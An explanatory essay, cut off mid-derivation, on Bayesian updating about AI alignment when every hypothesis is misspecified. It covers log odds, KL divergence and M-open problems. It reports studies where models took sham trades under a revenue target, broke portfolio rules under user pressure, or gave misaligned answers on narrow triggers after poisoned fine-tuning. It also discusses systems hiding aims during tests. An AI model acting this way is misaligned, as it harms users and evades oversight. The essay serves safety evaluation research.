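# Bayesian updating on AI behaviour when every hypothesis about the system is false

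## How does updating on an AI system's behaviour work?

In Bayesian updating, an observer assigns a probability to each of several rival hypotheses, then revises those probabilities after every observation using a fixed formula called Bayes' rule. Doctors use it to get from a test result to the probability of a disease. People who watch artificial intelligence (AI) systems reason in much the same way, usually without writing out the arithmetic. They become more confident that a system is "aligned" (roughly, that it pursues what the people it works for intend) when it declines a harmful request, and more confident that it is "misaligned" (that it pursues something else) when it deletes a database nobody asked it to touch.

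The usual justification of Bayes' rule assumes that one of the hypotheses on the list is true, which is doubtful for AI systems. Training adjusts a system until its outputs score well, but it doesn't force the system's dispositions to fit either of two English words used as hypotheses, and they probably fit neither. The rule still returns a number between 0 and 1, and you can't tell from that number whether the assumption holds.

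### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A hypothesis, for Bayes' rule, has to be precise enough to give each possible observation a probability. "This system is misaligned" fails that test, because it leaves open how often a misaligned system misbehaves and on what kind of task. "This system takes a harmful action on 20% of tasks, whatever the task" passes. Write H for such a hypothesis and E for what the observer saw. Bayes' rule is then

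$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability the observer gave H before seeing E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of E under H. The result on the left, P(H | E), is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation.

The word "likelihood" is confusing because in ordinary English the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it is true, while in Bayesian updating it is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the term unfortunate but by now unavoidable, and uses United States mortality figures for 2000 to show how much the two probabilities can differ. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, but only about 8% of people that old died. Similarly, a misaligned system might behave well on 80% of tasks, but that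 doesn't mean a system seen behaving well is 80% likely to be misaligned.

A likelihood also depends on the test conditions, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* includes them in every likelihood, alongside the hypothesis. For an AI system, these conditions include the task, the instructions and the available tools. A hypothesis may give the same action quite different probabilities when these conditions change.

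### Odds and log odds

The awkward term in Bayes' rule is P(E), the probability of the observation averaged over every way the system might be. Nobody has that number. With two hypotheses, say A for "aligned" and M for "misaligned", one can write the rule out for each and divide, and P(E) cancels:

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(M \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid M)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(M)}$$

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. The evidence affects the odds only through this ratio. If an observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however alarming the observation looks.

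When the observations are independent given each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. That condition is easy to violate. If one quirk of a system shows up in fifty similar tasks, treating the fifty results as independent counts much the same evidence fifty times.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\text{posterior log odds} = \text{prior log odds} + \sum_i \ln \frac{P(E_i \mid A)}{P(E_i \mid M)}$$

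Each observation adds its log likelihood ratio to a running total. A positive term favours hypothesis A, and a negative one favours hypothesis M. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The statistician I. J. Good, a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, called the added quantity the weight of evidence. He recalls in *Weight of Evidence* that Alan Turing was using the Bayes factor there in 1941. Turing's unit was the ban, the weight of evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, and the staff counted in tenths of a ban, or decibans. Good thought a deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive.

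Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable on the loaded die, so it doubles the odds that the die is loaded, adding 0.693 nats to the log odds. Any other face has probability 2/3 on the loaded die and 5/6 on the fair one, a ratio of 4/5, so it subtracts 0.223 nats. Three throws without a six therefore nearly cancel one six.

### The log score and KL divergence

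One can also look at the same sum as a forecasting contest. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities to the possible outcomes and then one outcome happens. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to that outcome. It is 0 for an outcome forecast with certainty and falls without limit as the probability nears zero. Its negative is the log loss. (Writers differ over which sign to use, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out. Here a higher score is better.)

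The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the log likelihood ratio of an observation is A's log score minus M's. The log odds after a series of observations are therefore the prior log odds plus A's total lead in log score, and Bayesian updating shifts the odds toward whichever hypothesis has forecast better so far.

One reason to use the logarithmic score rather than another is that it is proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster maximises the expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. Other rules are proper too, but Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, adds that the log score is the only proper rule that is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened.

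For a fair coin, a forecast of 50% heads scores ln 0.5 = −0.693 on every toss. A forecast of 80% heads scores ln 0.8 = −0.223 when heads comes up and ln 0.2 = −1.609 when tails does, an average of −0.916. The 80% forecast scores higher on half the tosses, but on average it scores 0.223 nats per toss lower than the 50% forecast.

That average shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence: the expected log score lost by forecasting with a distribution q when outcomes really follow p. In symbols,

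$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the forecast q equals the true distribution p, and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when the two distributions are swapped. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the forecast is 50%, the loss is 0.193 nats per toss, but if the coin is fair and the forecast is 80%, the loss is 0.223. A forecast that gives zero probability to something that can happen has an infinite divergence from the truth, however good the rest of the forecast is.

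KL divergence also explains why gathering evidence helps. Good credits Turing with the observation that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative. If A is true, the average log likelihood ratio of A over M is the KL divergence of M from A, which cannot be negative. Individual observations may mislead, but on average each one moves the log odds towards the true hypothesis or leaves them unchanged. The proof weights each outcome by its probability under the true hypothesis, so it applies only if one of the two hypotheses is true.

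### Misspecification

Misspecification means that no hypothesis under consideration matches the process that produces the data. Jewson defines it for a family of distributions p(·; θ), one for each value of a parameter θ. The family is correctly specified if the data come from p(·; θ*) for some value θ*, and misspecified otherwise.

Some statisticians use "misspecified" in a looser sense. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, count a model as misspecified only when the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct. They borrow the comparison of a clock that keeps good but imperfect time, which people will call correct if the error doesn't matter for their purposes. The looser sense suits an analyst who already knows how much error is acceptable. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system usually doesn't know this, so the strict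 sense is safer because it leaves open whether a false hypothesis is close enough to the truth to act on.

The usual case for Bayes' rule depends on the assumption that some hypothesis is true because of how it interprets the prior. On the standard subjectivist reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayes' theorem, P(H) is a person's confidence that H is true. An observer who is certain that H is false should therefore give it a prior of zero. Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the system does. If both hypotheses have a prior of zero, the prior odds are 0/0 and there is nothing to update.

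The best-known argument for the rule has the same limit. The statistician Leonard Savage derived it in 1954 from axioms of rational choice. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, accept that derivation where the analyst knows the true family of distributions, and hold that talk of "inference" about its parameter is meaningless otherwise. For the practice of carrying on with a family one knows to be wrong, they cite a 1981 verdict by Goldstein: "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case". (They go on to build a different justification, which does without a true hypothesis.)

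Odds of 3 to 1 compare two hypotheses and leave out every other possibility. Reading them as "75% aligned" assumes that the two probabilities sum to 1, so that no other hypothesis could be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on inductive logic treats such a posterior as relative to the list of hypotheses, and shows that the posterior without that restriction can be lower but never higher. If evidence drives a hypothesis's probability close to 0 within the list, its probability therefore stays close to 0 when unlisted hypotheses are included. A probability close to 1 within the list may fall when they are included, because an unlisted hypothesis may fit the same evidence better.

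Adding "or something else" to the list of hypotheses does not help much, since nobody can calculate the probability of an observation under "something else". "Misaligned", in its everyday sense of "not aligned", is a catch-all of this kind. To calculate a likelihood, the observer has to replace it with one specific way of being misaligned, and the posterior is then about that specific way.

More observations reduce the prior's influence, but Jewson notes that more data generally cannot alleviate misspecification. The posterior typically concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, as *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states for a finite list of hypotheses. How bad this is depends partly on whether the truth could have been included in the list or is something nobody could write down.

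### An example with two contexts

In a deliberately crude, invented example, an AI system works on two kinds of task. On ordinary tasks, its instructions agree with its user's aims, and on goal-conflict tasks they conflict. The observer records whether the system takes an unsanctioned action, which is one it takes on its own that violates norms or the intentions of the people it works for. An observation without such an action is called clean. The observer has two hypotheses about how often the system takes unsanctioned actions, and its real rates differ from both.

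| Rate of unsanctioned actions | Ordinary tasks | Goal-conflict tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The system in fact | 2% | 12% |
| Hypothesis "aligned" | 1% | 1% |
| Hypothesis "misaligned" | 20% | 20% |

A serious hypothesis that the system is misaligned may well predict good behaviour in tests, because a system with bad aims could have reason to hide them. The example leaves this out to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

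Each hypothesis predicts the same rate in both contexts, so only two log likelihood ratios are possible.

| Observation | Log score of "aligned" | Log score of "misaligned" | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ln 0.99 = −0.010 | ln 0.80 = −0.223 | +0.213 |
| Unsanctioned action | ln 0.01 = −4.605 | ln 0.20 = −1.609 | −2.996 |

A clean observation multiplies the odds of "aligned" by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. That is just under one deciban, which by Good's estimate an observer would barely notice. An unsanctioned action divides the odds by 20, or 13 decibans, enough to cancel the evidence from about fourteen clean observations.

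Suppose the observer starts at even odds and sees twenty clean observations. The log odds rise from 0 to 4.262, which is about 71 to 1, or a posterior of 98.6% for "aligned". Then the system takes one unsanctioned action. The log odds drop to 1.266, which is about 3.5 to 1, or a posterior of 78%. A more suspicious observer, who began with only 10% on "aligned", adds the same total of 1.266 nats from the twenty-one observations and ends at 28%. The two observers reach different posteriors only because they started with different priors, since they give the evidence the same weight.

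The figures would have been the same whether the twenty-one tasks were ordinary ones, goal-conflict ones or a mixture, because each hypothesis gives both kinds of task the same rate. The system's real rate is six times higher when instructions and aims conflict, so no hypothesis with a single rate can match it. Replacing 1% and 20% with better numbers would bring the hypotheses closer to the truth, but both would still be false.

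## Can any hypothesis about a trained AI system be true?

In the two-context example, the observer could fix the list by adding a hypothesis with rates of 2% and 12%. That works only because whoever made up the example chose those rates. With a real system, nobody knows the rates or whether "ordinary" and "goal-conflict" are the right contexts to separate, so it isn't obvious that there is a true hypothesis to add.

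### M-closed, M-complete and M-open

In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced three terms for the situations an analyst may face when comparing statistical models. The M in each term stands for the list of models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) defines them roughly as follows. A problem is M-closed if one of the hypotheses on the list is true, although the analyst doesn't know which. It is M-complete if a true hypothesis exists but isn't on the list. It is M-open if the analyst knows that the truth isn't on the list and can't write it down, perhaps because she lacks the time or expertise, or because the calculation is too difficult.

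Writers define the boundary between M-complete and M-open problems differently, as *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) acknowledges. That paper calls a problem M-complete if one can conceive of the process that produces the data, even if the process is too complex to include among the candidate models. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) is stricter, requiring the analyst to have actually formulated a "belief model", a description she would accept as the truth, whether or not she can work with it. The "M-completed" view in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) requires less, because the analyst gives up on a true model and keeps only a reference model for judging the simpler ones.

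An analyst who has a belief model can work out how well each crude hypothesis would forecast if that model were right, while an analyst without one can only compare the crude hypotheses with each other. The *Cheat Sheet* also warns that treating an M-complete problem as M-closed will often produce biased predictions from a wrong model, and that an analyst who treats an M-open problem as M-complete may end up approximating a "true" model that doesn't exist.

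All three terms describe what an analyst knows and has listed, so different terms can apply to two people studying the same system. In the two-context example, the list omits the real rates. The problem is M-complete for the reader, who knows those rates, and M-open for the observer, who doesn't. Adding the hypothesis with rates of 2% and 12% makes it M-closed for both. Outside invented examples, though, M-closed and M-complete are both "a simplification of reality" (*Bayesian Aggregation*, 2019).

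### Systems with a planted objective

The closest thing to an M-closed problem in AI is identifying the objective of a system that someone deliberately trained to have a known hidden objective. Suppose a developer trains ten systems, each towards a different objective. If the developer gives one to an investigator and asks which it is, one of the ten answers is true by construction.

The investigator still has no likelihoods. The developer knows which behaviour the training encouraged, but not how often the finished system will show it or where else it will turn up. To find out, the developer would have to train many systems towards each objective and count what they do. The hypothesis "This system came out of training recipe 7" would then have a likelihood, and it might be true.

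In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on a set of recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The results contradicted the natural hypothesis that the trained system would poison fish dishes and otherwise behave as before. It gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. For the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% were misaligned.

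An investigator can know exactly what went into the extra training data and still not know what disposition the system will end up with. When an objective has been planted, she has a true statement about the training, which is much more than she usually has, but the system's behaviour can still match none of the hypotheses on her list.

### What the weights settle

An ordinary trained network looks M-complete. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them. The weights and the rule for sampling outputs together determine the probability of every possible response to a given input. The developer therefore has a full and true description of the system, but it's far too large to reason with.

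Nobody has to read this description to use it, since running the system amounts to sampling from it. A developer can take a thousand goal-conflict tasks, run the system on each a hundred times, and see how badly "aligned" and "misaligned" forecast the results. That is what a belief model is for. For behaviour on a fixed set of inputs, then, I think the M-complete label is right. (It hardly depends on having the file, either. An outsider who can run the same system as often as she likes gets most of the same benefit.)

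The label fits behaviour after release much less well, because that behaviour also depends on inputs the weights don't contain. A system that works through many steps with software tools responds to whatever users, websites and other systems send it. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market built at Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, language models run six firms, including two rival coffee roasters. The researchers gave both roasters a revenue target and put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in charge of one. It sought sham trades, in which the two roasters sell each other the same goods at an absurd price so that both can book the revenue. Such trades went through in all three runs when a second copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival roaster, but no such trades went through when Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran it. GPT-6 Astra had the same weights throughout, so forecasting whether it would complete a sham trade also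 required a description of the other firm.

The weights also don't come with labels such as "aligned", and nobody knows how to translate billions of numbers into a claim about what the system pursues. A developer who holds the weights is therefore in an M-complete position about the system's outputs on given inputs, but in an M-open position about its goals.

Everyday talk of "aligned" and "misaligned" systems is M-open by the *Cheat Sheet*'s criterion, because nobody has formulated the fuller description that the two words would abbreviate. Calling it M-complete, on the grounds that anyone can conceive of a network with weights, wouldn't help the person using the words, because they still couldn't score "aligned" against a network on situations where nobody has run it.

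### How random are a system's errors?

A very simple hypothesis about goals would be that the system pursues one fixed goal, right or wrong. Such a system ought to fail in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far language models do this. They split a system's error on a question into bias, which is the part that stays the same when the system tries again, and variance, which is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

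$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Error-incoherence is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is inconsistent. On multiple-choice questions, the error is the average log loss. Write f for the probabilities that a system gives to the options on one attempt, y for the correct answer (as a distribution with all its probability on that option), and f̄ for the average of the attempts, which the authors take over log probabilities and then rescale. The split is then

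$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f(y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, \bar f) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\right]$$

where the first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance.

The arithmetic is simpler for coding tasks, because each test either passes or fails. If a system fails a test with probability p, its expected squared error is p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p. A system that fails a test on 12% of attempts has an error-incoherence of 88%, and one that fails it on 92% has an error-incoherence of 8%.

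The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all mid-2025 systems that newer ones have since overtaken. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions (the GPQA and MMLU benchmarks), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, including a system's own survival. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. The weights stayed fixed, and only the random sampling changed, along with the worked examples in the prompts for GPQA and MMLU. The same weights can therefore produce all the variation they found, because the weights determine the probability of each answer for a given prompt, and random sampling selects one.

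On every task, the errors became less consistent as the systems reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were clearly less consistent, though about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 systems made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were no more consistent than those of small systems, or even less so. The authors call that trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest value of a function. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably.

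Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They also say that their method can't confidently measure much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives, because bias only makes sense relative to a target, such as a correct answer or a passing test. For the open-ended safety questions, they could report only how much the answers varied.

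### Objections to the "hot mess" result

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected more to the interpretation than to the measurements. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM argues that "incoherence", defined as the share of error due to variance, has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A system with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, yet it could still pursue goals against people's interests. He also reads the results on scale as pointing against the paper's interpretation, because in most experiments larger systems were at least as consistent as smaller ones.

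One of the researchers replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". In a longer reply, Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologised for the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do.

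RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about systems that hide bad aims. RobertM complains that the paper more or less assumes they don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM tells another commenter that such a system could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. The experiments don't support either side, because an exam question with a known answer gives a system little reason to reveal a hidden aim.

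*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of the result on reasoning length. A short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of a question's answer options, while a long chain can lead to nearly any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of how the question is built, whichever system answered it. The researchers split the attempts at a single question, but this doesn't rule out that explanation.

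The variance may also include several kinds of failure. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes systems that lose track of an instruction over a long task, systems that never look for the information they need, and systems whose values are off in some region. Its proposed test is to repeat the relevant instruction just before the decision and see whether the failure goes away. The three accounts assign different probabilities to the result, so they could serve as rival hypotheses in a way that "incoherent" can't. The post doesn't report running the test.

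Even if the paper's measurements are accurate, randomness alone doesn't make every hypothesis false. The hypothesis "The system takes an unsanctioned action on 12% of goal-conflict tasks, at random" could be true of a system whose errors are 88% variance. The measurements count against the hypothesis that a system always acts on one goal. A hypothesis with a fixed rate is harder to defend when the rate depends on the situation.

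### The same system in different situations

The evidence for that kind of dependence is strong, and some of it is very recent. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight language models simulated economic jobs with rules attached. They kept the decision and the rule fixed and varied where the pressure to break the rule came from. One job was to manage a portfolio with a cap on how much of a risky asset it could hold. When the user asked outright for a trade above the cap, none of the eight systems made one. When the user gave only a target for returns and never mentioned breaking the cap, two systems broke it in 92% and 94% of cases, and two more did so in over 30%. (These rates leave out the cases in which a system took no action.)

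Across all 828 cases, most of these systems broke rules more often when the user asked them to than when no one did. The o3-mini system, for example, broke rules in 18% of cases without any request and in 34% when the user asked. The rate also varied with the kind of rule. GLM-5, which had the lowest overall rate of the eight, never discriminated on protected attributes such as sex, yet it misused private information in 42% of the privacy cases.

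These failures don't look much like a hot mess. By the arithmetic above, when the violation rate is 92%, variance accounts for at most 8% of the error. The two systems broke the cap almost every time in one setting and never in the other, so their behaviour was quite consistent within each setting.

*CoffeeBench* shows the same pattern with newer systems. In the main runs, the researchers told each firm to maximise its net income but set no target, and they saw no misconduct by any of the eight systems tested. Sham trades appeared only after they added a revenue target of $20,000 and a threat of replacement. Adding one sentence, either a warning of an audit or a ban on fraud, was enough to stop trades at inflated prices. Each condition had only three runs, and the prompt practically encouraged misconduct by declaring every other measure irrelevant. Still, an observer who had seen only the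 runs without a target would have had no reason to expect sham trades.

The trigger can also be much less meaningful than money. Dubiński and colleagues trained systems on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and code with deliberate security holes. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt told the system to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25%. I can't think of any theory of the system's goals that would have predicted in advance that the answer's format would matter.

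Other work finds that pressure can build up without anybody applying it. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), longer tasks and unreliable tools alone made systems break more of the user's constraints, although some of the increase may just be loss of reliability. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measures the effects of twelve such features of the environment on misaligned actions.

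Some evidence points the other way. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 systems on 37 behaviours, from honesty to accepting shutdown, and found that a system that does well on one tends to do well on the others. A single statistical factor accounted for 60% of the variance in the scores. The factor is less certain because they tested fewer systems than behaviours, and it correlates at 0.72 with a general index of capability.

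Even if the factor is real, it describes differences between systems. It can support the claim that one system behaves better than another, but it doesn't imply that any one system behaves equally well in every area. Mistral Large 3 averaged 3.84 out of 5 on accepting human correction and 2.39 on not manipulating people, and no single level of "alignment" fits both numbers.

Asking a system to describe itself doesn't provide the missing hypothesis either. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) compared 25 language models' answers to personality questionnaires with the advice they gave in realistic situations. The models often rated themselves low on impulsiveness but leaned towards the impulsive option in their advice.

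### "It will cause a catastrophe" is either true or false

One can object that people care much more about whether the system will cause a catastrophe than about whether "aligned" is a well-formed hypothesis. Once somebody has defined "catastrophe", the system either will cause one or it won't, so one of those two answers is true and it makes sense to have a credence in it.

I think the objection is correct about truth but doesn't solve the problem of updating. "This system will cause a catastrophe" is a proposition with a truth value, and an observer can give it a prior. To update on a test result, she also needs a likelihood, and the proposition doesn't supply one. A system that will cause a catastrophe might misbehave often in tests. It might hide its aims and behave perfectly, or it might be a harmless-looking system that someone later connects to the wrong machinery. Write C for the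 proposition and H₁, H₂ and so on for the detailed ways in which it could come true. Then

$$P(E \mid C) = \sum_k P(E \mid H_k)\,P(H_k \mid C)$$

provided that each way is detailed enough to settle the probability of E by itself. The likelihood of C is an average over the detailed hypotheses, weighted by how probable each would be if C were true. Statisticians meet the same problem whenever a model has an unknown parameter. *Bayesian comparison of stochastic models of dispersion* (2022) counts such a model as a complete hypothesis only once it comes with a prior over the parameter's values.

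The weights in this average can matter more than the evidence. Take the twenty clean observations from the two-context example. Suppose that a system that won't cause a catastrophe takes unsanctioned actions on 1% of tasks, and that a system that will cause one is either open or hidden. An open one takes such actions on 20% of tasks, while a hidden one takes them on only 1% during tests.

| Share of the hidden variety, if the system will cause a catastrophe | Factor by which twenty clean observations raise the odds of "no catastrophe" |
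|---|---|
| 0% | 71 |
| 10% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

The proposition and the evidence are the same in every row, but the evidence is worth 71 to 1 in one row and only 2 to 1 in another. The difference comes entirely from the detailed hypotheses and the weights the observer gave them, and those hypotheses probably match no real system. So even when a question has a true answer, the observer may be calculating its posterior from false hypotheses.

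### What "near enough" has to be measured against

A more practical objection is that no scientific model is exactly true, and people use them anyway. If "aligned" is near enough to the truth, why worry? As with the clock in Nott and colleagues' comparison, an error that makes no difference to anybody's purposes is harmless. (Whether a false hypothesis can be partly true in some more general sense is a separate question.)

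Whether a false hypothesis is "near enough" to the truth depends on what it is used for and in which situations. In the two-context example, "aligned" predicts unsanctioned actions on 1% of tasks, but the real rates are 2% on ordinary tasks and 12% on goal-conflict tasks. If a company is willing to use the system as long as the rate stays below 5%, relying on this hypothesis leads to the right decision for ordinary tasks but the wrong one for goal-conflict tasks, where a thousand tasks would bring about 120 unsanctioned actions instead of the expected 10. With a limit of 1.5%, the company would make the wrong decision for ordinary tasks too. The hypothesis has to be near enough in the situations the system will meet in use, which may not resemble the tests.

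The posterior can't show whether a hypothesis is close enough to the truth, because it only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other. *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* (2016) reports a simulation in which one of two candidates received a probability of 1 within the list, although both scored close to zero on an absolute measure of fit. That measure compares each candidate with a flexible reference model, which stands in for the unknown truth. In another simulation, the reference model missed a subtle cyclic pattern in the data, so the estimated distances from the truth were wrong. Someone testing an AI system could make the same mistake by using the system's average behaviour over a large set of standard questions as the reference. For the systems that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code, that average would have shown almost no misbehaviour.

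## Where does the posterior go when every hypothesis is false?

Suppose the observer in the two-context example runs 200 ordinary tasks and sees 4 unsanctioned actions, which matches the system's real rate of 2%. Each of the 196 clean observations adds 0.213 nats to the log odds for "aligned", and each unsanctioned action subtracts 2.996. If she started at even odds, she ends at +29.8 nats, or about 8.6 trillion to 1 for "aligned", even though that hypothesis puts the rate of unsanctioned actions at 1%, half the real rate.

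Given enough data, correct Bayesian updating usually puts almost all the probability on one hypothesis on the list, even if all of them are false. KL divergence determines which one.

### Why the KL-closest hypothesis wins

Write p for the true distribution of outcomes under the tests used, and q_A and q_M for the distributions that "aligned" and "misaligned" predict. After n independent tests, the log odds are the prior log odds plus one log likelihood ratio, ln(q_A(x)/q_M(x)), for each outcome x. Now divide by n. The prior log odds are a fixed number, so their contribution shrinks towards zero. What remains is the average of n independent draws of the same quantity, and by the law of large numbers it approaches the expected value of that quantity:

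$$\frac{1}{n}\,\text{log odds}_n \;\to\; \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{q_A(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

The weights are p(x) because the real system produces the outcomes, whatever the hypotheses predict. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) inside the logarithm splits it in two:

$$\ln \frac{q_A(x)}{q_M(x)} = \ln \frac{p(x)}{q_M(x)} - \ln \frac{p(x)}{q_A(x)}$$

The average of each term on the right is a KL divergence, so

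$$\frac{1}{n}\,\text{log odds}_n \;\to\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_M) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_A)$$

If "aligned" has the smaller divergence, the limit is positive, so the log odds grow roughly in proportion to n and the odds grow exponentially. With more than two hypotheses, the same comparison holds for every pair, so the KL-closest hypothesis ends up with a posterior near 1, provided that no other hypothesis is equally close and its prior wasn't zero.

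The derivation does not require q_A or q_M to equal p. If one of them does, its divergence is zero and the posterior concentrates on it, which is the familiar result that Bayesian updating converges to the true hypothesis.

On ordinary tasks, "aligned" has a divergence of 0.0039 nats per test and "misaligned" has one of 0.1528. The difference is 0.1489 nats per test, or 29.8 nats over 200 tests. If the observer had also listed a hypothesis with the correct rate of 2%, the same 200 tests would have favoured it over "aligned" by only 2.2 to 1, and reaching 2,500 to 1 would have taken about 2,000 tests. The factor of 8.6 trillion comes from how badly "misaligned" predicts ordinary tasks and is no evidence that "aligned" is true.

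### The conditions

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied a statistical model with an adjustable parameter without assuming that any value of the parameter was right. He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set of values as data accumulate. He called this set the asymptotic carrier. It depends on the model, the values the prior allows and the real distribution of the data. The set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is wrong, and the posterior need not settle into a fixed distribution over them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single value.

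*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to models that a finite number of parameters cannot describe. In these models, the posterior also concentrates near the KL-closest distributions. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the conditions for this result. The closest distribution must have a finite divergence from the truth, and the prior must give some probability to every neighbourhood of it. Each alternative's likelihood ratio against the closest distribution must have a finite average. Finally, the set of alternatives must be simple enough for data to separate the distant ones from the closest distribution.

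With two fixed hypotheses and independent tests, the main thing to check is whether one hypothesis is strictly closer to the truth than the other. Richer models can fail the conditions for the posterior to settle on the closest hypothesis. Bochkina discusses a linear regression with uneven noise in which the posterior misses the KL-closest parameter. Giving the data less weight can fix this.

### Why the posterior has the wrong width

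An observer may prefer to estimate the rate of unsanctioned actions rather than choose between 1% and 20%. She would then set a prior over all possible rates and report a 95% credible interval, a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

When the model is correct, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies this practice. With a lot of data, the posterior approaches a normal curve whose width matches how much the estimate would vary if she repeated the study. The 95% interval therefore contains the true value in about 95% of repetitions.

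Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) that the posterior still approaches a normal curve when the model is wrong. The curve centres near the KL-closest value, but its width is generally wrong, so a 95% credible interval may contain even that value much more or less than 95% of the time.

Their theorem has two main conditions, as *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains. The log likelihood must look more and more like a parabola near the KL-closest value, and the posterior must concentrate there at the matching rate. For independent observations, that rate is 1/√n, and fairly standard smoothness assumptions are enough. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the smoothness assumptions for models whose log likelihood is concave in the parameter,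 as long as the prior is log-concave too.

Repeated runs of the same task can make the posterior too narrow. Suppose the observer picks 100 goal-conflict tasks at random and runs each one ten times. Suppose also that the system takes an unsanctioned action in all ten runs on 12% of such tasks, and never does on the rest. Her model treats the 1,000 runs as independent, although they provide only 100 independent observations.

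Two quantities are needed to find the correct width. Treat each task, with its ten runs, as one observation x, and let θ be the rate. Then

$$D = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d^2}{d\theta^2} \ln q(x;\theta)\right], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\theta} \ln q(x;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

both at the KL-closest rate, with the averages taken over the real distribution. D is the average curvature of the log likelihood, and V is the variance of its slope. With n tasks,

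$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{1}{nD}, \qquad \text{actual variance of the estimate} \approx \frac{V}{nD^2}$$

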